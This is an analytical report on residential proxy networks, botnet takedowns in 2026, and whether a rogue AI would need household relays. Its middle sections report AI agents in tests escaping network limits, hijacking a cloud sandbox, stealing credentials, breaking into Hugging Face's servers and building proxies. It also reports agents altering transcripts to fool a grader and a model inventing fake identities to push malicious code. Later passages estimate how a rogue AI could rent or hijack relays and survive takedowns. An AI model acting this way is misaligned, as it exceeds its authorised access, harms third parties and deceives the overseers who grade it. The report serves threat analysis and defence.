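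Synthient counted about 9.2 million domains and subdomains that residential proxies visited in May 2026. Most received very little of the traffic, which was concentrated on large companies such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart. Video streaming and other media made up 41.0% of Popa's targeted domains. Synthient believes, with moderate confidence, that much of this was a mixture of scraping, automated use and attempts to log in with stolen passwords, since criminals resell streaming subscriptions. Advertising accounted for 9.3% of the traffic, and most of that was fraud, in which publishers use fake visitors to increase what advertisers pay them.

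Qurium's findings on the same network were different. For *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests*, Qurium installed Popa's apps on machines in several places and recorded the traffic passing through them for a few days. The largest category by volume was traffic to systems that work out which advertisement led a customer to install an app. Ticket sales, cryptocurrency exchanges, account registration and spam were also prominent. Nearly a fifth of the requests went to something other than an ordinary encrypted website.

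These accounts need not conflict, because Synthient's 41.0% is a share of domains, whereas Qurium ranked its categories by number of requests. Half of Qurium's 10 million requests went to just 70 domain names. Synthient found that one customer with a lot of money can change what a whole network carries, so the proportions from one month or network are weak evidence of those in another.

### AI developers and the demand for home addresses

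Security researchers disagree about how much of this demand comes from AI. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told Krebs on Security in October 2025 that AI had turned scraped data into a commodity that "had to be collected". Kilmer said collectors for AI projects often turn to home relays when a website puts its content behind a login or requires an app. Sundvall and Brunsdon call AI-related scraping a major driver of demand. They saw monthly lookups of proxy services' domain names on Infoblox customers' networks rise by about 25% between January 2025 and April 2026, from nearly 400 billion to more than 500 billion.

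That increase shows that devices were contacting proxy services more often, but not why, because a lookup by a relay in an office contains no information about the customer using it. Synthient based its more sceptical view on where the traffic went, although Brundage told iTnews that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand". Destinations also reveal little about purpose, since someone downloading videos to train a model and someone testing stolen streaming passwords may visit the same site.

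The evidence that AI developers scrape on a large scale is stronger than the evidence that they do it through home internet connections. Krebs on Security reports more than 70 copyright lawsuits against technology companies that have acknowledged large-scale scraping. In a survey of online research archives, over 90% of respondents said that aggressive bots visited their archives, usually more than once a week. But AI companies run many scrapers openly from their own servers. Other developers may buy data from a scraping firm, which may hire a proxy service, so the developer never has to deal with the company that supplies the home IP addresses.

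The companies named in these disputes reject the accusations. The AI search company Perplexity told iTnews it did not use Olostep, a scraping service aimed at AI companies, or Mellowtel, related software that turns people's connections into relays. It also denied Cloudflare's claim that Perplexity's bots evade blocking. Reddit sued the proxy company Oxylabs and several others in October 2025, alleging they had disguised scrapers as ordinary people to take Reddit's content from Google's search results. Oxylabs told Krebs on Security it was "shocked and disappointed", and argued that no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it. Bright Data, whose proxies Sundvall and Brunsdon found on more than half of their customers' networks, said every household in its network had to opt in.

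### How many addresses a rogue AI would need

From day to day, a rogue AI would need current information from the web, such as prices, contact details and news of security flaws. It would not need to repeat the collection that went into its own training. To train a successor, it might want a large part of the web, but it could download existing public collections, and it would need a data centre's worth of processors to make use of them.

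One copy would need very little help with this. The browsing agent in the earlier example opens a page every ten seconds, or 8,640 pages a day. Spread over 500 websites, that is about 17 pages a day from each, well below a rate limit of 100 an hour.

Ten thousand copies with the same habits, all connecting through one address, would request 7,200 pages an hour from each website. They would need 72 addresses to stay within the limit. Websites that block connections from data centres might force them to use home addresses, but commercial pools contain millions of those. The copies could easily rent 72 at the prices in "The market in residential addresses". They could also share what they had read, so that each page had to be fetched only once.

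Opening accounts takes many more IP addresses. If an email provider accepted two new accounts a day from each address, 10,000 copies of the AI would need 5,000 addresses to open one account each on the same day. Human customers probably already open accounts in bulk this way. A researcher who examined Qurium's recordings found close to 85,000 connections to the registration server of GMX, a free email provider.

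A rogue AI that had taken over a few valid accounts could avoid most of this. It could use whatever services those accounts gave it, at a normal pace, and constantly changing its IP address would make the accounts look stolen. It would need many home IP addresses when many copies had to look like different people. Even then, services that ask new customers for a phone number or payment card will turn away copies that can't supply them.

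## What AI agents have done with other people's machines

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests at OpenAI took over other people's machines and accounts, and an agent in tests at the UK AI Security Institute invented false identities online, all without being told to. What these agents took or made, and what they used it for, is direct evidence on premise 4, that a rogue AI would need what relays provide. The evidence is limited because none of the machines in the published accounts was a household device, and because the agents were only partly rogue, since the people running the tests could still switch them off.

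### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can break into software through a particular flaw. The agents worked in isolated environments on OpenAI's own systems, but they got past their network limits, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to search about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95%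 of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated grader would read their records and fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn more about this grader from material stored at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used such a grader, so the agents could have just handed in their answers. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted outside machines to help them get a better score.

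### A cloud sandbox as a launchpad

The agents' main base outside OpenAI was a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted programs) that a customer had set up at the cloud company Modal. The customer's application did not require a login, and on 9 July agents took full control of the sandbox. Modal confirmed to OpenAI that the agents had not broken into Modal's own platform.

Hugging Face described the sandbox as a "control, staging, and egress base" in a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. This means the agents issued instructions from it, kept files there and sent traffic out through it. They queried other companies' services with leaked credentials, forwarded requests and published results where other agents could find them.

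They had internet access before they took the sandbox, but only through an indirect route that limited the kinds of request they could make. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the sandbox was useful because it could run scripts and send requests under a user's login, including when OpenAI's own environment could not reach Hugging Face directly.

This is good evidence for part of premise 4. Nobody had told the agents to use a relay, but they found they needed one and took it. They also needed a machine that would run their programs. A hijacked television box could run small scripts, but the agents had no reason to look for one when a cloud machine was open to anyone who found it.

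The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's servers, according to the company's account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, so the agents first had to get their own code running inside the company. Late on 12 July they used credentials stolen there to connect the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, and about two hours later they were downloading its private source code. They needed access from inside the company's network to do this, which no number of home internet addresses would have given them.

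### Message boards, storage and command channels

The agents used different services to talk to one another, store files and control the servers they had captured.

The agents communicated through a software package repository that OpenAI ran for them, leaving short messages as folder names. Some set up mailboxes, and the agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, as the controller of the Mozi botnet had signed its orders. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

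This channel was awkward for anything longer than a sentence or two. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,161 files that agents shared on it between 7 and 13 July, split into almost 973,000 pieces. The agents also kept files outside OpenAI, in somebody's account at a company that stores software, using login details they had found in a public archive. From 9 to 13 July they used the account to hold stolen credentials, replies from other services and code for their attacks.

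The agents controlled the captured servers by leaving commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A script on each server checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes command channels that moved themselves between public services. A Hugging Face server that contacts Hugging Face's website probably looks normal, so the dataset gave the agents some cover, whether or not they chose it for that reason. But Hugging Face, the company they were attacking, could delete the dataset.

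Fortune (2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had counted four accounts its models had broken into, on four public services. Hundreds of agents could therefore attack a large technology company using only a few outside services. Many agents had already stopped running by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the rest and contacted Modal to have them removed from the sandbox.

### The processing power the agents left alone

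The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and started a program with wide privileges on another. This gave them a good opportunity to take processing power, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any agent running a model on a captured machine or trying to copy its own model there. The models kept running at OpenAI, and the captured servers provided data, credentials and access to more machines.

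This is only weak support for the view that outside machines are more useful to an AI for their connections than for their processors, because OpenAI was already providing all the processing power the agents used. A rogue AI that had lost its developer's hardware would need to replace that hardware before it had much use for relays.

Each agent had a limited budget for its work and had to stop when the budget ran out. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board, dealt with this by passing its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget. Other agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them looked for another machine to keep running on.

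The worm built by Guan and colleagues and the agents in the self-replication tests did take over machines for their computing power. But those experiments are poor evidence of what an agent would choose to take, because the researchers designed them to produce this behaviour.

### Whether the agents were hiding

The argument about household devices assumes that a rogue AI would want a disguise. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, such as a scanner that rejects files containing passwords. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. In one of the clearest examples, an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. Another chose one stolen credential over others because the account looked more established and seemed more likely to get a request approved.

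The agents put far more work into deceiving the grader. At least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% replaced some outputs with false ones, apparently only in small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts.

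Other accounts contain possible signs of concealment. Hugging Face wrote about separating real damage from "decoy activity", and Willison lists cleaning up among the agents' steps. But an investigator might mistake a failed attempt for a decoy, and a program may delete its files because it has finished with them.

The agents don't seem to have made much effort to hide their connection with OpenAI. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it did not know which model was behind the attack. But when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about stolen credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation, along with the outside storage account. The agents may therefore have stayed anonymous for about a week after the break-in without trying to.

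This evidence is a poor guide to how an AI would behave if it expected people to shut it down. These agents expected a computer program to judge them and hid from it. An AI that expected a human investigation might put as much effort into hiding from people. The search for concealment was also imperfect, because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

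### An agent that considered residential proxies

On 10 July some agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face and request access to private datasets. The site rejected some of them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Human customers use residential proxies because sites reject data-centre addresses in this way.

At least one agent seems to have thought of the same solution. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase a passage of its reasoning in which it noted that Hugging Face was still blocking every proxy it had tested, and decided to try others "that might appear to be residential IPs". They marked the quoted words as ones they were unsure how to interpret, and they do not report what the agent did next, so the passage shows at most that an agent had the idea. The agent was trying to get past an automated filter, and nothing in the passage suggests that it was thinking about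 human investigators.

The agents managed without home IP addresses because they had stolen credentials. One of them had found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset that morning. OpenAI told the investigators it had not seen any agent succeed in opening a new account. The logins let the agents do much of what new accounts would have allowed, including uploading files.

Searches for this topic found no documented case of an AI agent sending traffic through residential proxies on its own initiative, though this does not show that it has never happened. The passage about proxies came from a search of about 285 transcripts for attempts to get round security checks. Wijk and colleagues repeated the search on the full set of about 1,300 but did not have time to read much of the analysis, so the transcripts may contain other examples. Lumen found files on a server it linked to NetNut,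 but they point to people using AI tools rather than to an agent acting on its own initiative.

### The web proxy of 26 May

About six weeks before the break-in, other OpenAI agents in an unrelated research workload had built a relay of their own. They could already reach the web through a service that OpenAI controlled. They found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and, at 20:49 on 26 May, used them to set up a small web proxy on Spaces, where Hugging Face users host their own applications.

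Five minutes later the proxy carried its first outside request, a Google search for a file that agents had been trying to download from Hugging Face. At 21:08 agents set up another proxy from a second account, sending the request through the first proxy. OpenAI has no evidence connecting any of this with the July attack.

This is the closest any of these agents came to the predicted behavior, because the proxy's only known purpose was to pass traffic along. But the agents set it up in minutes with a hosting page and somebody else's login, without needing a device in anyone's home. The proxy would have provided little cover, because the websites it contacted would have received a hosting service's address.

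The agents' reason for wanting a second proxy is less clear, and OpenAI does not give one. Sending the request through the first proxy would have made it harder for Hugging Face to see where the request came from, so the agents could have been trying to stay anonymous. They might also have wanted a spare, or been testing what the first proxy could do.

### Fake identities in the British tests

In tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents disguised who they were, but not where they were connecting from. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

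In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, according to Scientific American. The maintainer refused. The Decoder reports that nobody had told the agent to invent identities.

Home IP addresses would not have helped with the maintainer, who could judge contributors only by their accounts and messages. They might have helped with the website hosting the project, which could have linked the fake contributors if they all connected from one address. But a handful of fake contributors would need very few addresses.

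Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, says that machines attacked other machines in earlier incidents, while in this one an agent chose to manipulate people. It also says the agent doctored the record when caught. If so, this is stronger evidence of an agent hiding from a person than anything reported from the Hugging Face attack. But Willison quotes AISI as saying it was unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test, it might have behaved differently towards someone it knew to be real.

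Two weeks earlier, the OpenAI agents had decided against a much milder approach to a person. The Modal sandbox held credentials for sending email, and one agent proposed a polite message asking the owner of a private dataset for access, and sought the others' consent. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, although both were using a hijacked machine at the time. Agents evidently differ in which kinds of deception they will use, so one model's behaviour is weak evidence of how another will behave.

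The table lists what the agents took in each incident and what they seem to have wanted it for.

| Incident | Resource taken | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, 26 May 2026 | Hugging Face users' credentials and hosting pages | A network route, used to search for a missing file |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | A customer's sandbox at Modal | A network route and a place to run scripts and keep files |
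| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | An account at a company that stores software | Storage for credentials and attack code |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | A public dataset on Hugging Face | A command channel for captured servers |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face's own servers | Data and credentials that might help with the test |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, July 2026 | Online accounts under invented names | Disguise, to get malicious code approved |

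## Whether a rogue AI would need a botnet, and how long it would last

When OpenAI's agents needed a network route in 2026, they used an unsecured cloud sandbox or someone else's login, and none had to hijack a household device. This and the low price of home IP addresses count against premise 5, that household devices offer a rogue AI something it could not get more easily elsewhere. The premise is more plausible if the AI is trying to disguise a lot of traffic or expects sellers to cut it off.

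### Four sources of network access

An AI that did not want to connect from its own address could open an account with a cloud company or a VPN, which sends customers' traffic through its own servers. It could also rent residential proxies, hijack devices, or take over other people's accounts. The typical proxy price in this table comes from Santos, and the other entries are judgements.

| Source | Cost | Records that others hold | Effort | How people might notice |
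|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or VPN account | Usually a few dollars a month | Customer, payment and connection records | Low, if the company accepts the customer | Websites recognise a data-centre address, or the company questions the account |
| Rented residential proxy | About $3 per GB, sometimes far less | The seller's logs and a payment, often without a name | Low | Websites spot automated behaviour, or police investigate the seller |
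| Hijacked devices | Nothing for traffic, but servers and domain names cost money | Software on every device, and network operators' traffic data | High and continuous | Many devices contact the same server |
| Stolen account | Nothing, or the price of a login | The service's login and activity logs | Low, if someone has left a login exposed | The owner or the service sees unfamiliar activity |

A cloud or VPN account is enough for a rogue AI when the type of IP address doesn't matter. But commercial VPNs often use infrastructure that websites can identify, according to IPinfo's *Inside Japan's Residential Proxy Networks and the Challenges of Detecting Abuse*. A stolen account would make the AI look like an existing customer, but only until the owner notices. If a task requires a residential IP address, the AI would have to rent access to one or hijack a device that has one.

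Renting often leaves little trace of the customer's identity. Santos found that many proxy services ask for no customer information and accept cryptocurrency. Some services leave identity checks to resellers. hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* points out that a reseller may be one person in a country that does not enforce cybercrime laws. A renter still has to reveal some IP address to the seller's gateway.

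Some people who run AI hacking agents already use residential proxies. In November 2026, the security company Check Point reported on exposed control panels for ARTEX, a framework that hands parts of a hacking operation to AI agents. Some operators had set their agents to use residential proxies to obscure traffic and get around blocking, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next Global Cyberattack Could Have Your Home IP Address*. Check Point did not identify the homes involved, so the operators may have rented the proxies or hijacked them, though renting would have been much less work. People chose these settings, so the case is not evidence of what an AI would choose for itself.

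### What renting would cost

Relaying a few logins through a home connection costs almost nothing, but relaying the traffic of the browsing agent in the earlier example would cost $2,340 a month at the typical price. A data-centre GPU at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $1,460 a month and could serve several agents at once, so the relays could easily cost more than the computing. For 10,000 such agents, the relays would cost $23.4 million a month.

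Most of that traffic would not need to look like household traffic. If only 1% did, the bill for 10,000 agents would fall to $234,000, or about $23 each.

The AI would pay nothing for traffic sent through hijacked devices, because the owners pay for their own connections. But if each home carried 260 MB a day, which families would be unlikely to notice, 10,000 agents would need a million homes, nearly as many as the XCPE botnet had. The AI could use just 10,000 homes if each carried one agent's entire traffic, but then more of the owners would notice slow connections.

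The work of running a botnet might deter an AI less than it deters a criminal gang. Copies of a capable model could write software, register domain names and replace lost devices day and night. But they would need computing power, which the AI would have to buy or steal and could use for something else.

### What hijacking adds

A botnet's owner doesn't depend on a seller for access, as someone renting proxies does. When Google took IPIDEA's websites offline in January 2026, customers could not log in to add money or renew their subscriptions. Bitsight's research accounts ran out of bandwidth, so Bitsight could not see IPIDEA's exit devices for 24 days. A rogue AI that rented from IPIDEA might also have lost its relays, but it could have switched to another service, since Santos lists more than 150.

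Hijacking devices also avoids leaving records with a proxy seller. But NetNut needed more than 1,000 servers, and an AI with a network of that size would have to get servers and domain names from many companies that keep customer records, instead of relying on one proxy seller.

Controlling the devices would also let the AI try to reach other machines in the same homes, or earn money by selling access to the relays. It could decide how much traffic each home carried, whereas a renter shares exit devices with strangers whose abuse may get the address blocked.

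Premise 5 therefore looks false for an AI that has some money and needs a few hundred home IP addresses. It is more plausible for an AI that has no money, wants to send most of its traffic through homes, or faces sellers who carefully vet their customers. Even then, stolen accounts might be enough.

### Whether anyone would notice a new botnet

A botnet can attract attention before its owner uses it. Lumen searches its backbone traffic for clusters of unusual activity and says it often detects a botnet as soon as the control server comes online. For example, if several Asus routers in different places start contacting the same server, Lumen's system logs the activity immediately and the company investigates. Even if encryption hid what the routers were sending, it would not hide that they were all contacting the same server.

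Lumen sells protection against these botnets, and it says only "often", so it may miss some. Even botnets that are detected promptly may keep running for a long time. Lumen tracks more than 30 malicious proxy botnets, which together have close to 20 million addresses a day, and it has years of data on many of them. SocksEscort sold addresses from the summer of 2020 until the operation led by the U.S. Justice Department disrupted it in March 2026. Popa had also been running since 2020, according to Proxyway, a site that reviews proxy services, and it lasted until July 2026.

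These two lifetimes of more than five years are not typical of botnets, because one that disappears within a few weeks is unlikely to draw an international police operation. But they show that a relay network does not have to be invisible to survive for years.

A newcomer might try to hide on devices that already have other infections. Lumen, for instance, often found G3Proxy's malware alongside Popa. An investigator who found both on a television box might blame one of them for traffic that a third, unknown program sent.

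This would obscure who controlled the traffic but do little to hide the botnet itself. The devices would still have to contact a new server, no matter how many other programs they were running. Researchers also closely watch heavily infected devices. Synthient collects the traffic of high-risk proxy SDKs in bulk, and Bitsight's sinkholes record millions of infections a day. Rival botnets might also delete the newcomer's software.

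Kimwolf, which spread through other companies' exit devices, is a partial test of this idea. After Synthient published its research, dozens of proxy companies fixed the weakness Kimwolf had used. Krebs on Security reports that Kimwolf then broke up into much smaller pieces. But Kimwolf had launched record flooding attacks, and a botnet that only relayed traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

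Small, quiet networks also get caught. LapDogs is a relay network of hacked home routers, smart devices and rented servers that serves Chinese state hackers. The security company SecurityScorecard found it in 2025, when it had just over 1,000 infected devices, through a certificate made to look like the Los Angeles Police Department's. In 2026, Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu of Dakota State University found its new servers because the operators had reused a file name. According to Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026), they explained that attackers are human and find it hard to change their behaviour. An AI might be more careful, but copies of one model might tend to choose the same names and write similar code.

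Defenders would probably notice a rogue AI's botnet but mistake it for another criminal proxy service. Because so many of those are already running, the mistake might protect the botnet for months or years. This would end if someone connected the botnet with a rogue AI, since governments would then have good reason to deal with it before the others.

### The takedowns of 2026

Defenders acted against several large relay networks in 2026. Their reports measure size in different ways, so the figures in this table are not directly comparable.

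| Date in 2026 | Network | Reported size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | IPIDEA | Peak of 2.8 million exit devices a day in Bitsight's study | About 25% fewer devices and a third less traffic |
| March | SocksEscort | 369,000 addresses offered since 2020 | Authorities disconnected the infected routers |
| May–June | ASOCKS | 17 million addresses (Dutch police) or 100,000–200,000 devices (Lumen) | The botnet went down, but the service continued |
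| July | NetNut | At least 2 million devices | 99.92% fewer exit addresses per hour |
| 2 November | XCPE | More than 1.3 million devices | Google expected at least 10 million more devices to lose contact |

Google's legal action against IPIDEA removed millions of devices from IPIDEA's network but impaired only part of its infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Google's disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. IST reports that Google also removed hundreds of apps that contained IPIDEA's software.

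The action against SocksEscort went further. Police seized 34 domains and 23 servers in seven countries, and US authorities froze about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency (Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud*). In the same month, Lumen acted against Doppelganger, a smaller proxy service that used infected routers.

The figure of 17 million for ASOCKS is at least 85 times Lumen's daily average of 100,000 to 200,000 devices for the botnet behind it. The Dutch police may have counted every address the service had offered over a long period, including ones it resold from other networks. Lumen's average still describes a large botnet, but judging the takedown by the higher figure would greatly overestimate its effect.

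NetNut had grown more popular with criminals since the action against IPIDEA. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that, in one week of June, it saw 316 groups of attackers using addresses it suspected were NetNut exit devices. In *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, Krebs (2026) reported that Brundage of Synthient expected the seizure to have a big impact because NetNut matched IPIDEA in size and price and many other services resold it.

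XCPE was different because defenders acted against both the servers that controlled the malware and the manufacturer that had installed it. Google's figure of 10 million more devices was a forecast of what would happen when the control domains of Videostrong's customers went offline, so it is weaker evidence than a count made afterwards.

Three weeks later, HUMAN Security announced that it had disrupted BADBOX 3.0, which ran mainly on cheap television boxes. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) reports that the BADBOX software enrolled devices in eleven proxy networks. One of these, PXYEDGE, appears to be a network that researchers exposed while investigating BADBOX 2.0, now operating under a new name with about 200,000 devices. The operators kept their software on public code sites and had several backup copies, so removing one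 copy would not have stopped the downloads.

The newest case, from 3 December, is the LapDogs network. Four of its control servers shut down over the summer after the security company Cisco Talos named them. Help Net Security reports that the network was running again on new servers within a month. Wong and Welu watched those servers for about a month as they approached full operation, then reported them to the FBI.

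### How quickly the networks recovered

IPIDEA was working again within hours of Google's action, according to Lumen, although its losses lasted for months. By mid-May it had moved its devices to new control servers, and in early July it grew larger than it had been before the takedown.

Santos dates the recovery much earlier. When Bitsight regained access to IPIDEA's services around 25 February, it counted 2.24 million exit devices on the first day, close to the level before the takedown. Bitsight was counting devices that customers could use through five of IPIDEA's brands, while Lumen was counting devices that contacted IPIDEA's own control servers. A company that bought access to other botnets could have plenty of devices to sell long before it rebuilt its own botnet, which would explain both dates.

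Lumen's own numbers are harder to reconcile. It says IPIDEA now has close to ten million addresses a day, about six million more than just after the takedown. IPIDEA would therefore have had about four million just after the takedown and, if that was a 25% loss, only a little over five million before it. Either IPIDEA is now nearly twice its old size, or the initial drop was much larger than the lasting loss.

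While Bitsight was locked out of IPIDEA, it could see what many of the infected devices were doing. Just before the takedown, about 300,000 Vo1d infections had been relaying traffic for IPIDEA. Closing IPIDEA's shops left the television boxes infected, and on 15 February Bitsight found 429,687 Vo1d infections relaying traffic for other services. Santos concludes that the operators had redirected their devices to other proxy companies while they rebuilt.

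The ASOCKS service recovered even faster by reselling other services' proxies, although its botnet did not. Immediately after the Dutch action, Lumen saw ASOCKS servers sending large amounts of traffic to the gateways of two other proxy services, and ASOCKS customers noticed almost no interruption. NSOCKS, which Lumen had disrupted in 2024, struggled for about six months and also turned to reselling. It warned its customers that some of the new proxies might be of "worse quality".

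Some losses did last. Popa shrank by about 15% when Google acted against IPIDEA and had not fully recovered by the time of its own takedown. Lumen reports that ASOCKS has not rebuilt its botnet. A proxy service can therefore survive without its original devices, but it may have to pay its competitors for replacements.

### Resale and overlapping pools

A proxy company can replace lost devices quickly because its competitors sell access to theirs. Lumen describes how a company with 500,000 devices of its own can offer customers five million by reselling access to other companies' devices. After IPIDEA lost devices, it still had connections to at least four large proxy services.

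Published counts of shared addresses fit this explanation. The providers linked to IPIDEA shared 74% to 88% of their addresses with at least 11 other services, according to data that IPinfo gave iTnews. Across the whole market, 46% of proxy addresses appear in more than one pool, and IPinfo found 9% in ten or more. IPinfo's co-chief executive, Ben Dowling, told iTnews that action against one brand does not remove its addresses from the market.

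Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown*, the most detailed study of a takedown, reports that NetNut fell from about 1.2 million addresses an hour to almost none over roughly 60 hours. Layer3 Intel then looked for those addresses in other proxy networks over the next 14 days and found 78.8% of the ones it had seen on NetNut in the last one or two days.

Some of NetNut's addresses would have disappeared without any takedown, so Layer3 Intel repeated the analysis for a date in early June, when NetNut was operating normally. That time, 86.3% of the freshest addresses reappeared. Layer3 Intel used such differences between the two analyses to estimate that the takedown had removed about 1.06 million addresses from the whole market, or about 3% of the 33 million it had seen on NetNut in the final month.

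Cassar, a co-founder of the security company Peakhour, calls the study useful but warns that a returning address may not belong to the same device. The internet provider may have given the address to another household, or two devices in one home may belong to different proxy networks. The estimate also rests on one comparison date and has no published margin of error. Layer3 Intel is hostile to Google and accuses the company of choosing targets to protect its search results from scraping.

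Layer3 Intel also found that 27.9% of the addresses NetNut had in its final month were in Bright Data's network after the takedown. It treats this as evidence against Bright Data's claim that householders opt in. Cassar's warning applies here too, because an address does not show what the householder agreed to. Synthient has more direct evidence that proxy companies share devices. It saw devices on the Popa botnet carrying traffic for both IPIDEA and NetNut.

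Proxy use on company networks did not visibly fall after the takedown of IPIDEA. Sundvall and Brunsdon found that more than 65% of Infoblox's cloud customers had devices that looked up proxy services' domain names in 2026, and they saw no reduction after January. Their data cover companies, not homes, and stop in April, before the actions against NetNut and XCPE. A lookup shows only that a device tried to contact a proxy service. A device that has lost its gateway might try more often, so lookups could stay high even if less traffic was getting through.

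More recent figures also show a large market. IPinfo reports that the proxy addresses it observes fell by only about 3% worldwide between August and November, while those in Japan rose by about 40% to 461,000. Japan had 1.09% of the total, which implies about 42 million worldwide. The count ended on 8 November, six days after the announcement about XCPE, too early to show the full effect.

These recoveries depended on buying from competitors, which an AI with its own botnet might not be able to do. If it had hijacked devices to avoid dealing with proxy sellers, after a takedown it would have to buy from them or infect devices in new homes. The market's resilience therefore helps an AI that rents proxies more than one that hijacks devices.

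### What removing the relays would achieve

If defenders cleaned every device in a rogue AI's botnet in one day, the model would keep running because it would already be on other hardware, as household relays are far too weak to run a large model. But it would lose access to those home addresses. Websites that block data centres would reject its connections, and services might flag accounts that suddenly connected from somewhere new. If it connected to websites directly, its server's address would be visible to them, and investigators could use that address to identify the hosting company.

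Someone would still have to switch off the machines that ran the model. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each. Hardware like that has an owner, uses a lot of electricity and usually sits in a data centre whose staff can disconnect it. Defenders would have far fewer machines to deal with than in a botnet of a million home television boxes.

A smaller model would be harder to remove. A 27-billion-parameter model can fit on one gaming PC, so an AI of that size might have thousands of running copies. Any AI could also leave a copy of its weights in storage, where it would use almost no power and do nothing to attract attention. Switching off every running copy would then stop the AI only until a person or another program started a stored copy.

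The order in which defenders act also matters. The household devices store the gateway's address, and the gateway may store the address of the machine behind it. If defenders cleaned the devices first, the AI might notice and move before they reached the gateway. But waiting would leave the relays available for more attacks. Wong and Welu faced a similar choice with LapDogs, and stopped watching when they judged that the servers probably posed an imminent danger to civilian infrastructure.

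### Policy proposals

Most current proposals aim to reduce the supply of relay devices. IST suggests working with app stores and retailers, which decide what software and hardware reaches homes, and asks what help they need to recognise proxy SDKs. Plume's *Industry Takedown of Botnet Hidden in More Than 1.3 Million TV Set-Top* (2026) reports that after XCPE, Google changed its security review and banned Videostrong and any future affiliates from making devices with Google's apps preinstalled.

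A ban of this kind works on manufacturers that want Google's certification. The BADBOX 3.0 operation used cheap uncertified models, so Google had no approval to withdraw. Retailers could refuse to sell such devices, but that would not affect those already in people's homes. Better device standards would therefore reduce the supply slowly, as owners replaced old televisions and routers.

Governments could also require proxy companies to check their customers and prove that device owners have agreed. Cassar thinks a company should be able to trace each connection it sells to a device's enrolment and to evidence of consent. This would be difficult when a company buys capacity from a reseller. But it would give honest companies a reason to stop buying from suppliers who can't explain where their devices came from.

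Customer checks would matter particularly to a rogue AI that rented its relays, because it would have no legal identity of its own and would need a stolen one or a person willing to help. But it could still rent from companies that ignored the law, and some of these are out of its reach. About a month after the action against IPIDEA, G3Proxy's operators moved their control servers from mainly American networks to Chinese ones. Lumen believes they did this to avoid a similar takedown.

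Internet providers could block the servers that control proxy botnets even when those servers are abroad, and Google and Lumen both want them to. This could cut off thousands of infected homes from the servers at once, without waiting for each owner to find the infected television box. Lumen also wants providers to count how many of their customers' devices contact these servers, and to check whether the provider itself had permitted it. Many internet contracts forbid customers to resell their connection, so even a householder who agreed to join a proxy network may have broken the provider's rules.

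Defenders would have to keep updating their blocks because the servers move. Only 15% of IPIDEA's devices still used its old control servers after the migration that ended in May. Wong and Welu concluded from LapDogs that blocking addresses is not enough, since attackers expect to lose them. Large internet companies are alarmed, according to Whittaker, by a threat they know exists but cannot see well. The providers, researchers and police in IST's discussion agreed that providers could not solve the problem alone.

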